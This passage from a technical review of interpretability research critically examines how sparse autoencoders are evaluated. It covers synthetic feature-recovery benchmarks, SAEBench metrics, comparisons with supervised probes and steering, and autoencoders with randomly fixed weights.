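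Korznikov and colleagues made the test harder by putting 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, a ratio of 32 instead of 2. On average, 20 features were active in each sample. Every autoencoder had the correct settings, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20.

In the first version of the data, all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

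Korznikov and colleagues write that an explained variance of 0.67 would usually pass for reasonably strong reconstruction. In only 100 dimensions, however, even a dictionary unrelated to the features could do better. Among 3,200 random directions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it. Removing the vector's component along that direction takes away about 12% of its squared length. Repeating this 20 times leaves

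0.88²⁰ ≈ 0.08

so 20 well-chosen random directions could explain roughly 90% of the variance. An ordinary encoder chooses all its latents at once and does less well, but 0.67 was never good evidence of recovery on these data.

The second version has a long tail of rare features, as language models seem to. The most common feature is active in about one sample in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Matryoshka found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

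These percentages count rare and common features equally. With this distribution, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for 50% to 59% of all the times any feature is active, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. If TopK recovered mostly common features, it missed few of the features active in a typical sample. Training on squared error also favors common features, since rarely active ones contribute little to the error. A researcher looking for a particular rare feature would still probably not find it with any of the four designs.

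### Does the hard limit explain TopK's lead?

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit of k active latents per sample, which leaves training less room to find other representations. The other designs control only the average number of active latents. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it separately.

The strict limit doesn't fit the data, because the number of active features varies between samples, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 in the version with equally common features. More than 40% of samples contain over 20 features, so a TopK autoencoder can't activate enough latents for them. BatchTopK can use more latents on these samples and fewer on others, and otherwise differs little from TopK. *Sparse but Wrong* also predicts that TopK will mix features when some samples contain more than k of them, because mixing then lowers the error. Slight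 mixing would leave most similarities above 0.8, so the 99.9% result doesn't contradict that prediction.

Since BatchTopK's sparsity rule allows the true dictionary, it failed either because the dictionary it learned has a lower error than the true one or because training didn't find the true one. Starting a BatchTopK autoencoder at the true dictionary would help separate these explanations. If training moved away from the true features, the loss would be at fault, and if it stayed there, the search would be. *Sparse but Wrong* used this test on its smaller datasets.

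TopK's 99.9% also measures only directions. Suppose that 20 features are active with strength 1. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude, so the active features add noise with a standard deviation of about √20 × 0.1, or 0.45, to the reading along any other feature's direction. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would then have readings above 1, but only about 10 of the 20 active ones would. A simple encoder would therefore often activate the wrong latents even with a perfect dictionary. A fuller test of recovery has to check when latents are active as well as their directions.

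### How SynthSAEBench generates its data

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) measures both on data designed to resemble a language model's activations more closely. The standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active per sample. It adds three kinds of structure.

Some features are much more common than others, with frequencies that follow a power law, as word frequencies do in natural text. Features are also correlated. For each sample, the generator draws a set of correlated random numbers, one per feature, and switches on each feature whose number exceeds a threshold, which is higher for rarer features.

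The third kind of structure is a hierarchy covering 10,880 of the features, which provides the conditions for absorption. It consists of 128 trees, each with three levels below the top feature. Each feature above the lowest level has up to four more specific children. A child can be active only when its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". At most one child of each parent can be active at a time, and its strength rises with the parent's.

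The recommended autoencoders have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they assume that autoencoders for language models are always too small. It also makes hedging possible, in which a latent includes part of a feature that has no latent of its own.

### Matching directions and matching activity

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well the directions match. It pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs so that their total similarity is as high as possible, and then averages:

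MCC = average of |cosine similarity| over the matched pairs

Unlike MMCS, MCC pairs each latent with at most one feature. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, an MCC of 0.78 means that the latents have an average similarity of 0.78 to their paired features, not that the autoencoder has found 78% of the features. A random dictionary would also score above zero, since each random direction has a similarity of about 0.15 to its nearest feature.

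The second measure is an F1 score for each latent. It uses the same formula as the scores for names and their order in the IOI task, but the property is whether the true feature closest to the latent is active. The benchmark counts a latent as active whenever its strength is above zero, and reports the average F1 score over latents.

Absorption and hedging affect the two measures differently. Suppose a latent points exactly along a general feature, but more specific latents replace it in a quarter of the samples where that feature is active. Its similarity to the feature is 1, but its recall is 0.75 and its F1 score is 0.86. In the earlier hedging example, the latent pointed along 0.96f₁ + 0.29f₂ and was active exactly when f₁ was. Its F1 score is 1, but its similarity to f₁ is 0.96.

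### Where reconstruction and recovery disagree

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder (ReLU with an L1 penalty, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit) at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each setting. They didn't include plain TopK. Instead of using a separate encoder, Matching Pursuit repeatedly picks the latent that best matches what is left of the activation and subtracts that latent's contribution, much as in the calculation with random directions.

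Matching Pursuit had the highest explained variance but low MCC and F1 scores. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best scores on both of these measures of feature recovery, despite poor explained variance. BatchTopK and JumpReLU fell in between, with similar results. Choosing an autoencoder by its reconstruction would therefore have meant choosing one of the worst at finding the features.

A further experiment helps explain the Matching Pursuit result. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso fixed L0 at 25 and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features the same. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, the other designs explained less of the variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more of it while its MCC and F1 scores fell. Its step-by-step search seems to use the overlap to find combinations of latents that reproduce an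 activation without matching the features that produced it. This is good evidence that a better encoder can improve reconstruction without improving the dictionary.

Correlation between features had a similar but weaker effect. As correlation increased, explained variance rose for every design except Matryoshka, whose results suffered from dead latents. F1 scores fell slightly. This fits the theory that mixing correlated features can lower reconstruction error.

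Raising L0 increases recall but lowers precision, because latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but are also active more often when the features are absent. No L0 gave a nearly perfect F1 score for any design. The data have an average of 34 active features, but the best L0 for these autoencoders is probably lower, because they can match at most a quarter of the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an L0 of 25 for most of their further tests. Matryoshka autoencoders did much worse at the lowest L0 values, apparently because many latents were almost never active.

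*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), a post about later work on the benchmark, reports best Matryoshka scores of 0.88 for F1 and 0.78 for MCC. For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a linear probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, and the probes had an average F1 score of 0.974. The probes had the advantage of training on labels, but their scores show that linear probes can detect most of these features accurately. Overlap between features therefore can't account for most of the autoencoders' errors on this dataset.

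The MCC score has a lower ceiling. The post describes a decoder with 4,096 latents that was given the true strengths of the features, so every latent was active exactly when it should be. Its MCC was still only about 0.87. Training on squared error evidently moves an undersized dictionary's directions away from the true features even when the activations are correct, as hedging would predict.

Most of this pattern held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the hierarchy deeper or changed the correlations and firing rates. The main exception was that when they made each feature's strength vary much more between samples, MCC rose and F1 fell for every design. The plain L1 autoencoder then had the best MCC, which they couldn't explain.

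### How far the two datasets agree

Both sets of experiments show that good reconstruction can accompany poor recovery, but they disagree about Matryoshka autoencoders. These were among the worst at finding features in 100 dimensions and the best on SynthSAEBench. The data alone can't explain the difference, because Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and again found TopK best and Matryoshka worst:

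| Design | Explained variance, k = 20 | MMCS, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | MMCS, k = 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

They present these results as confirming that explained variance is misleading. It is misleading as an absolute measure, since BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance with an average similarity of only 0.32. But it ranked the designs correctly at k = 20, where the two columns give the same order, and at k = 100 only BatchTopK and JumpReLU swap places, by a tiny margin. Choosing by reconstruction would therefore have led to the right choice in this rerun, although it would have been a serious mistake in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments.

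Matryoshka scored 0.31 to 0.38 in one set of runs and up to 0.78 in the other. MMCS and MCC aren't directly comparable, but differences in training are a more likely cause of the gap. Korznikov and colleagues kept the hyperparameters from their own experiment, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted several designs to the benchmark and gave Matryoshka a new loss term to revive dead latents in each of its nested groups. That term helped most at low L0, so it might explain much of the gap at k = 20, but it is a less convincing explanation at k = 100.

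The results don't establish which design recovers features best. TopK led in all the synthetic tests that included it, but the same group ran all those tests, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test TopK with their training methods. Their Matryoshka autoencoders used the BatchTopK rule, so fairly good recovery doesn't require a strict limit on every sample.

Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's lead an artifact of their simplified data, because in tests on language-model activations, TopK autoencoders did little better than versions with parts fixed at random values. Those tests couldn't measure how many true features either version had found, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. TopK also kept its lead on SynthSAEBench, which is much less simplified.

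### What the experimenter builds in

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. They argue that if an autoencoder fails when the features really are sparse linear directions, it has little chance of working on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that a more realistic dataset would only make their test harder.

Both arguments assume that the synthetic data are otherwise no harder than real activations, which is doubtful for the 100-dimensional data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure overlap by the average similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour, which is about 0.15 on their benchmark. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the same measure is above 0.35. Overlap depends much more on the number of dimensions than on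 the number of features, so random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would reach an overlap of 0.35 only with more than 10⁶⁰ features. Korznikov and colleagues matched the ratio of latents to dimensions that researchers use in practice, but this made the overlap far greater. Real features may cluster, though, so some could overlap more than random directions would.

There is better evidence that SynthSAEBench is realistic, because it reproduces several results from language models. For example, Matryoshka autoencoders do well on it despite poor reconstruction, as they did in *SAEBench*, a set of tests on language models by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues. This agreement makes SynthSAEBench useful for finding out why a design fails. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also uses synthetic data to check the metrics themselves. But a dataset can reproduce a ranking for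 the wrong reasons, especially when its designers knew the ranking beforehand.

The larger limitation is that nobody knows what number of features, correlations or hierarchy would match a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to choose these settings themselves, and that real networks may have structure nobody has thought to include. Synthetic data also can't test whether language models have sparse linear features at all, because every synthetic sample is a sum of such features.

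Fixed settings also let researchers tune an autoencoder to one dataset without improving it on others. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, the AI model Claude spent about two days modifying autoencoders to raise their SynthSAEBench scores, with occasional human suggestions. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, about the level of the supervised probes, and MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. The changes included starting training with a higher L0 and lowering it gradually, which had also helped in *Sparse but Wrong*, and adding a single correction step to the encoder. With more than three such steps, explained variance rose but the latents matched the true features less well, as with Matching Pursuit.

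The post warns that some of the gains may be specific to this dataset. In early tests on language models, the correction step seemed to fail at the strength that had worked best on the synthetic data. At lower strengths, its effect was too small to distinguish from the noise in the language-model metrics.

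## Benchmarks on language models where the true features are unknown

Researchers can count how many true features an autoencoder has recovered from synthetic data, but with a real language model they can only test for properties that latents should have if they matched the model's features. For example, people should be able to describe the latents, and changing the latents for one concept should not affect other concepts. *SAEBench* (Karvonen et al., 2025) is the standard collection of such tests. Only one of its eight metrics, loss recovered, is traditional.

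Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders on the residual stream at a middle layer of two models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The seven designs were ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and p-annealing, a ReLU variant whose sparsity penalty changes during training. They used three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target L0 values from 20 to 640. They trained every autoencoder on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain differences in scores.

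### Matching latents to concepts

Sparse probing tests whether a single latent can detect a concept that people have labelled. The 35 tasks include identifying a person's profession from a biography, the sentiment of a product review and the programming language of a piece of code. For each task, Karvonen and colleagues average each latent's strength over each text and pick the latent whose average differs most between positive and negative examples. They then train a linear classifier on that latent alone and measure its accuracy on new texts.

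On Gemma 2 2B, classifiers trained directly on coordinates of the residual stream had an accuracy of 0.65, and all the autoencoders did significantly better. At the same layer, Chanin measured 0.72 for an autoencoder with 65,000 latents from Google's public collection, Gemma Scope. But the autoencoders' scores differed little between designs, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, so the test is a weak basis for choosing among them. A low score may also mean only that the dictionary represents the concept with several latents. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two and five latents, and the autoencoders' advantage over principal components grew.

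Automated interpretability tests whether someone could understand a latent from a short description. A language model, GPT-4o mini, reads texts that activate the latent and writes a description. It then receives 14 new texts in shuffled order, of which four activate the latent and ten are chosen at random. It uses the description to predict which texts activate the latent. The score is its accuracy, averaged over 1,000 latents.

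A judge that always answered "no" would be right on ten of the 14 texts, or 71%, so the useful range of scores is fairly narrow. Chanin measured 0.84 for the Gemma Scope autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues found that latents from the Gemma Scope autoencoders they tested scored consistently higher than neurons, principal components and coordinates of the residual stream. This is good evidence that latents are easier to describe than the obvious alternatives, but it doesn't show that the model uses them.

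The absorption metric tests whether a general latent stays active when a more specific one could replace it. Karvonen and colleagues use the first letter of a token as the general concept, because its correct value is always known. They train a linear probe for each letter and treat its direction as the true feature. They then find the main latents for the letter, usually one but sometimes more, and measure how much each active latent contributes along the probe's direction. When the main latents fall short of the full amount, the score for that token is

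absorption = (contribution of other latents) / (contribution of main latents + contribution of other latents)

Suppose the main latent for "S" contributes 1 on the token "short" and a latent for the word "short" contributes 3. The absorption score is then 0.75. Karvonen and colleagues average this over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly, and report one minus the average so that higher is better.

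With the settings they used, any other latent that points even slightly along the probe's direction counts as absorbing, so many small, accidental overlaps could add up to a high score. A low score can also be misleading. In the first version of the benchmark, ReLU autoencoders appeared to have little absorption. Karvonen and colleagues then improved the training and found that the ReLU design had the most absorption of all. They concluded that the earlier result probably came from the many dead latents in the first ReLU autoencoders.

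### Separating one concept from another

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether two concepts that often occur together have separate latents. In one version, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learns to use both gender and profession. They then find the latents most closely related to gender, set them to zero and test whether the classifier can tell professors from nurses in a balanced set of biographies. The score is

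SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best accuracy − accuracy before)

where the best accuracy comes from a classifier trained directly on the profession. If removing the latents raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.72 and the best accuracy is 0.90, the score is 0.4. The main results use 20 latents, which Karvonen and colleagues consider a practical number for a person to inspect.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this idea to several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. It assumes that each class has its own latents. Karvonen and colleagues train one probe per class, set the latents most relevant to one class to zero and compare the damage:

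TPP = (average drop in accuracy for the targeted class) − (average drop for the other classes)

For example, if removing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 0.30 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.02, the contribution to the score is 0.28.

Setting latents to zero is a demanding test because it removes a concept only if the researcher has found nearly all the latents that represent it. Steering can work with a few important latents even if many others represent the same concept. However, SCR and TPP never run the rest of the language model on the edited activation. They only test what a classifier trained by the researchers can detect in it, and the model itself may use different information.

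RAVEL tests how an edit changes the model's own answers. As in the earlier experiments with cities, a learned mask chooses which latents to copy from one entity to another, and the edit should change one fact without affecting the others. *SAEBench* uses cities and Nobel Prize winners, with 7,000 training examples, so its test is much larger than the one with 40 cities. The score averages two success rates, one for changing the intended fact and one for preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing could score close to 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87 with a supervised method that learned its own directions, while Chanin measured 0.71 for the Gemma Scope autoencoder.

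The last metric, unlearning, assumes that some latents are active on text about a given subject but rarely on other text. Karvonen and colleagues look for latents that are often active on biology papers and rarely on Wikipedia articles. Whenever one of these is active, they set it to a negative value. They try 16 combinations of settings and discard any that reduce accuracy on unrelated questions below 99%. An autoencoder's score depends on how far the best remaining combination lowers accuracy on questions about dangerous biology.

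This procedure chooses the best setting using the test questions, so the result is somewhat optimistic. Gemma 2 2B also did well on only one of the available unlearning tests without the edit. Low accuracy on that test shows that the model can't answer while the edit is in place, but not that the knowledge has been removed from its weights.

### Rankings by architecture

The designs differed clearly on the traditional trade-off between sparsity and loss recovered when L0 was below 100. BatchTopK was best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. At L0 between 100 and 500, most of the differences nearly disappeared, although p-annealing and ReLU remained behind.

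The other metrics gave a different ranking. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 latents and an L0 between about 40 and 200, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and sparse probing. Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical designs outperformed the others by 30–40% on SCR and absorption, though Matryoshka was the only hierarchical design tested. Among the remaining designs, p-annealing had less absorption than Gated even though Gated recovered more of the model's loss.

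This is good evidence against choosing an autoencoder by its trade-off curve alone, but the five wins aren't equally convincing. In a later audit, Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP at all. Matryoshka autoencoders were designed to reduce absorption, so success there was expected. Their lead on sparse probing was small at best, since they are the best design according to the paper but "near best" according to the update on the project's website. The RAVEL result may be the strongest of the five, because RAVEL measures the model's answers on a task that had no part in the design.

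Matryoshka's advantage also depended on sparsity, dictionary size and the model. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka was often no better than the alternatives, and ReLU autoencoders with 65,000 latents did best on single-latent probing. The advantage was weaker or absent with smaller dictionaries, and it didn't appear in Pythia-160M's SCR results. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this small model may not represent concepts such as professions well enough for the test to work. This is plausible, but the advantage might also not carry over to every model.

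#### Larger dictionaries

As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR fell for most designs but generally improved for Matryoshka. Among the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which use the JumpReLU design and have up to a million latents, larger ones also recovered more of the loss and had latents that were easier to describe, but did worse on absorption, SCR and TPP.

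Feature splitting could explain this pattern. A larger dictionary may replace one latent for a profession with many narrower ones, each easy to describe. Removing 20 of these would remove less of the concept. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of removed latents from 5 to 500 to test whether the fixed limit was responsible. Most designs still got worse with size, so the limit isn't the whole explanation. They also trained every dictionary on the same number of tokens, which may have left the larger ones less fully trained.

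#### The best L0 for each metric

The best sparsity level differs between metrics:

| Metric | L0 with the best scores |
|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Often low |
| Sparse probing | Moderate |
| Spurious correlation removal | Moderate |
| Loss recovered | High |
| Absorption | High |
| RAVEL | High, often above 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | High, often above 400 |

Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They hadn't expected RAVEL and TPP to favor such high values, and suggest that strong sparsity forces several concepts into each active latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument about L0 values that are too low agrees with this explanation, but their estimate for the same layer, 200 to 250, is above that range.

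A test's design also affects which L0 scores best. RAVEL's mask can change any number of latents, so an autoencoder isn't penalized for spreading a fact over many of them. In the IOI editing test, Makelov and colleagues usually allowed only a few changes, which favors autoencoders with few active latents. But TPP also limits the number of latents and still favors a high L0, so such limits can't explain every difference.

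### Human ratings and words with several meanings

In the Gated paper's rating study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found no clear difference between Gated and baseline latents. Raters should have noticed a difference if the better trade-off had produced clearer latents.

With only 342 latents, the study could have missed a modest difference. If half the latents came from each design and people found about half of all the latents clear, chance would often produce a gap of five percentage points between the designs. The result is evidence against a large improvement, but it doesn't show that Gated latents are no clearer. It has also been hard to distinguish designs with automated ratings, although Karvonen and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which most newer designs did better than plain ReLU.

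Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, ran a more specific test on 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, as with "space" in "outer space" and "the space between his teeth". If latents match meanings, the most active latent on the word should be the same in both sentences when the meaning is the same, and different when the meaning differs.

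Minegishi and colleagues trained autoencoders on GPT-2 Small and ranked them by F1 score, treating "same meaning" as the positive answer. ReLU did best, followed by JumpReLU, then TopK. They conclude that designs with a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error don't necessarily produce latents with clearer meanings.

The F1 score is a poor choice for this ranking because always answering "same" would score 0.67 without distinguishing any meanings. The accuracies below are calculated from the published scores at layer 4.

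| Method | L0 | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always answer "same" | – | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 50% |
| ReLU | 531 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 72% |
| JumpReLU, threshold starting at 0.001 | 729 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 50% |
| TopK, k = 384 | 383 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 67% |
| TopK, k = 192 | 190 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 53% |

The JumpReLU autoencoder almost always had the same most active latent, whatever the word meant. Even so, its F1 score was higher than that of the TopK autoencoder with k = 384, which separated many of the meanings. The ReLU autoencoder ranks first on both measures, although another table in the paper gives its accuracy as 66% for the same dictionary size. At layer 6, the TopK autoencoder with k = 384 was also close to chance, at about 52%.

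A larger problem is that most of these autoencoders weren't sparse by normal standards. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, and all but one of the autoencoders used between 190 and 831 active latents. The exception, a TopK autoencoder with k = 96, had an accuracy close to chance, but the comparison included no similarly sparse ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder. The newer designs are claimed to do better mostly at such low L0 values, often below 100, so the experiment barely tests that claim. Most of the autoencoders were also trained on the sentences from the word-meaning dataset, not on general text.

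Among public autoencoders trained on general text, one for GPT-2 Small had an accuracy of 66%, while those for Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B had only 51% and 52%. The Gemma result is poor, but the test may be too strict. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active latent may have nothing to do with the word's meaning, and a lower-ranked latent might separate the two senses perfectly. A dictionary can also lose accuracy by distinguishing meanings more finely than the labels do. The dataset counts an open space in the jungle and a space between teeth as the same meaning, so a dictionary with separate latents for clearings and small gaps would get this pair wrong.

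### Comparisons with supervised methods

Neurons and principal components are fairly weak baselines. People who want to detect or change a known concept can collect examples and train a method directly, so several groups tested whether autoencoders offer anything beyond that.

#### Detecting concepts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes/no tasks, from recognizing basketball players to deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page. They ran their main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B. For the autoencoder probes, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines applied five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, to the model's original activations.

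Their main comparison, which they call a quiver of arrows, imitates the choice a practitioner would face. For each task, they select the method that does best on validation data and measure its performance on separate test data. They do this once with only the baselines and once with the autoencoder probes added. Selecting on validation data prevents an autoencoder from winning merely because they tried many and reported the luckiest.

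With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding these probes slightly reduced average performance. This may not be surprising, since an encoder can't add information to the activation and can at best make the existing information easier to learn from. If a concept had its own latent, though, a few examples should be enough to find that latent, so autoencoders should have an advantage when data are scarce.

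Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding autoencoder probes produced no meaningful average improvement at any setting. In two further tests against logistic regression, an autoencoder probe did no better when up to half of the training labels were wrong, and it often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language.

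Some of the failures on unfamiliar texts came from irrelevant latents. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the eight selected latents included one for materials used in scientific experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank the latents by relevance and kept only the top one. On the altered texts, this raised AUC, a measure of how well a probe ranks positive examples above negative ones, by 0.024. On another task the gain was 0.052. In both cases the autoencoder had a more suitable latent, but the usual selection method also picked misleading ones.

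*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on such tasks. It also reports that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared when the researchers added a strong baseline, so earlier successes that had only weak comparisons deserve caution.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, whose members had developed the Gated and JumpReLU designs, reached a similar result in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Linear probes did better and required little compute. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. The two projects weren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

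#### Steering

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares methods for detecting 500 concepts and for steering a model towards them. In a typical steering test, the model must answer "where should I visit today?" while mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model judges whether the answer is fluent, relevant and includes the concept. To steer with an autoencoder, the benchmark picks the latent that best predicts the concept and increases its strength. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model better than the autoencoder did, as did fine-tuning the model on suitable examples. Four baselines, including logistic regression and prompting, also detected concepts better than the autoencoder.

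The steering result may reflect a poor choice of latent as much as a poor dictionary. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled latents with their own supervised procedure and found that autoencoders could come close to LoRA, an efficient fine-tuning method, on the same benchmark. Even when they used only the parts of the procedure for assessing interpretability, the chosen latents were surprisingly effective at producing the labelled concept. They also found evidence that a low L0 may not be crucial for this kind of steering.

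This weakens the conclusion that the dictionaries lack useful directions. But the new procedure needs supervision to find those directions, which the competing methods also use. Matching the performance of fine-tuning would not show that a latent is one of the model's own features, because a direction can push the model towards a topic without being how the model normally represents it.

### Finding concepts that nobody specified

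Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* that these comparisons test autoencoders on the wrong tasks. They point out that probing, steering and unlearning all begin with a concept the researcher has already named, so it makes sense to use examples or instructions for that concept. An autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts without being told what to look for, so they argue that its main strength is discovering unknown ones.

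Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" when researchers don't know in advance that it is relevant, even if the concept itself is familiar. A researcher knows what surprise is, for example, but may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks. An autoencoder can represent each headline by its active latents, and the researcher can then find which latents predict clicks and describe them. Peng and colleagues cite work of this kind on headlines and on differences between the parties in speeches to the US Congress. They also cite research at Anthropic on the concepts a language model represents while adding numbers or writing a poem.

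The distinction fits many of the negative results and explains why a supervised baseline can win even if the latents are meaningful. The automated interpretability scores partly support it, since latents were easier to describe than the other units that researchers could list without labels. But the positive examples don't all support the same claim. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that surprise affects clicks, they can test the idea on new headlines whether or not the language model uses that latent. A claim about how a model adds numbers, however, depends on whether the latents match the model's own computation. Peng and colleagues also count transcoders as sparse autoencoders, but transcoders predict a later layer's activations instead of reconstructing the current ones, so their successes are only indirect evidence about ordinary autoencoders.

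Kantamneni and colleagues provide some evidence against a general advantage in discovery. They also used latents to look for spurious correlations and mistakes in datasets, where the researcher doesn't know beforehand what the problem is. The autoencoders seemed helpful at first, but simple methods without them achieved similar results. Discovery tasks therefore need strong baselines too, although autoencoders may still have an advantage on harder problems, such as searching for unexpected behaviour in a large model.

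Omissions are also more serious when researchers use autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, because there is no list of expected concepts to check against. Makelov and colleagues could tell that their autoencoders had largely missed the subject's name in L10H0's queries because they already knew to look for it.

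## Random baselines, repeated training runs and audits of the metrics

Researchers can check how much the scores mean even when they have no list of concepts to look for. A high score is weak evidence if an autoencoder with random parts scores nearly as well, or if the score stays high when the language model has random weights. Researchers can also check whether a second training run produces the same latents and whether repeating a test gives the same result.

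### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they fixed or restricted some of the weights. They used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, with 131,072. Every version saw the same 500 million tokens in the same order. There were three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The dictionary directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the autoencoder learns.
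- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's directions stay random, so training can change only the thresholds and the dictionary.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each dictionary direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

According to the abstract, these baselines match fully trained autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The editing score comes from RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed without changing others. For reconstruction, the paper reports an explained variance of 0.79 against 0.85.

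No single baseline achieved all of these scores. The table shows scores for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma with an L0 of 160, averaged over three random seeds.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance of real activations | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
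| Frozen decoder, uniformly random | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The headline figures for reconstruction, interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, while the probing figure comes from the fully frozen one. On probing, the soft-frozen decoder does worse than the fully frozen one, and with five latents it scores 0.13 below the trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues drew the best frozen decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so it isn't entirely random either.

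The fully frozen decoder does much worse than a trained one on both reconstruction and editing. With JumpReLU autoencoders, its explained variance was 0.58, compared with 0.85 after full training. With BatchTopK at an L0 of 160 or more, its RAVEL scores in the main experiment were 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. An edit that does nothing can score about 0.5, so freezing the decoder removes most of the trained autoencoder's advantage over doing nothing. The IOI editing test also separated ordinary task SAEs from ones with frozen random directions.

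#### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

Korznikov and colleagues regard the soft-frozen decoder as nearly random. They calculate that the probability of a given feature direction lying within the permitted distance of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They also observed that a JumpReLU autoencoder reached an explained variance of 0.80 in the first 5% of training, when most of its directions had barely moved, and finished at 0.86. They suggest that autoencoders do well mainly through small adjustments to random directions.

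But a cosine similarity of 0.8 still permits a substantial adjustment. Let r be a latent's starting direction and f a feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The latent can then move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

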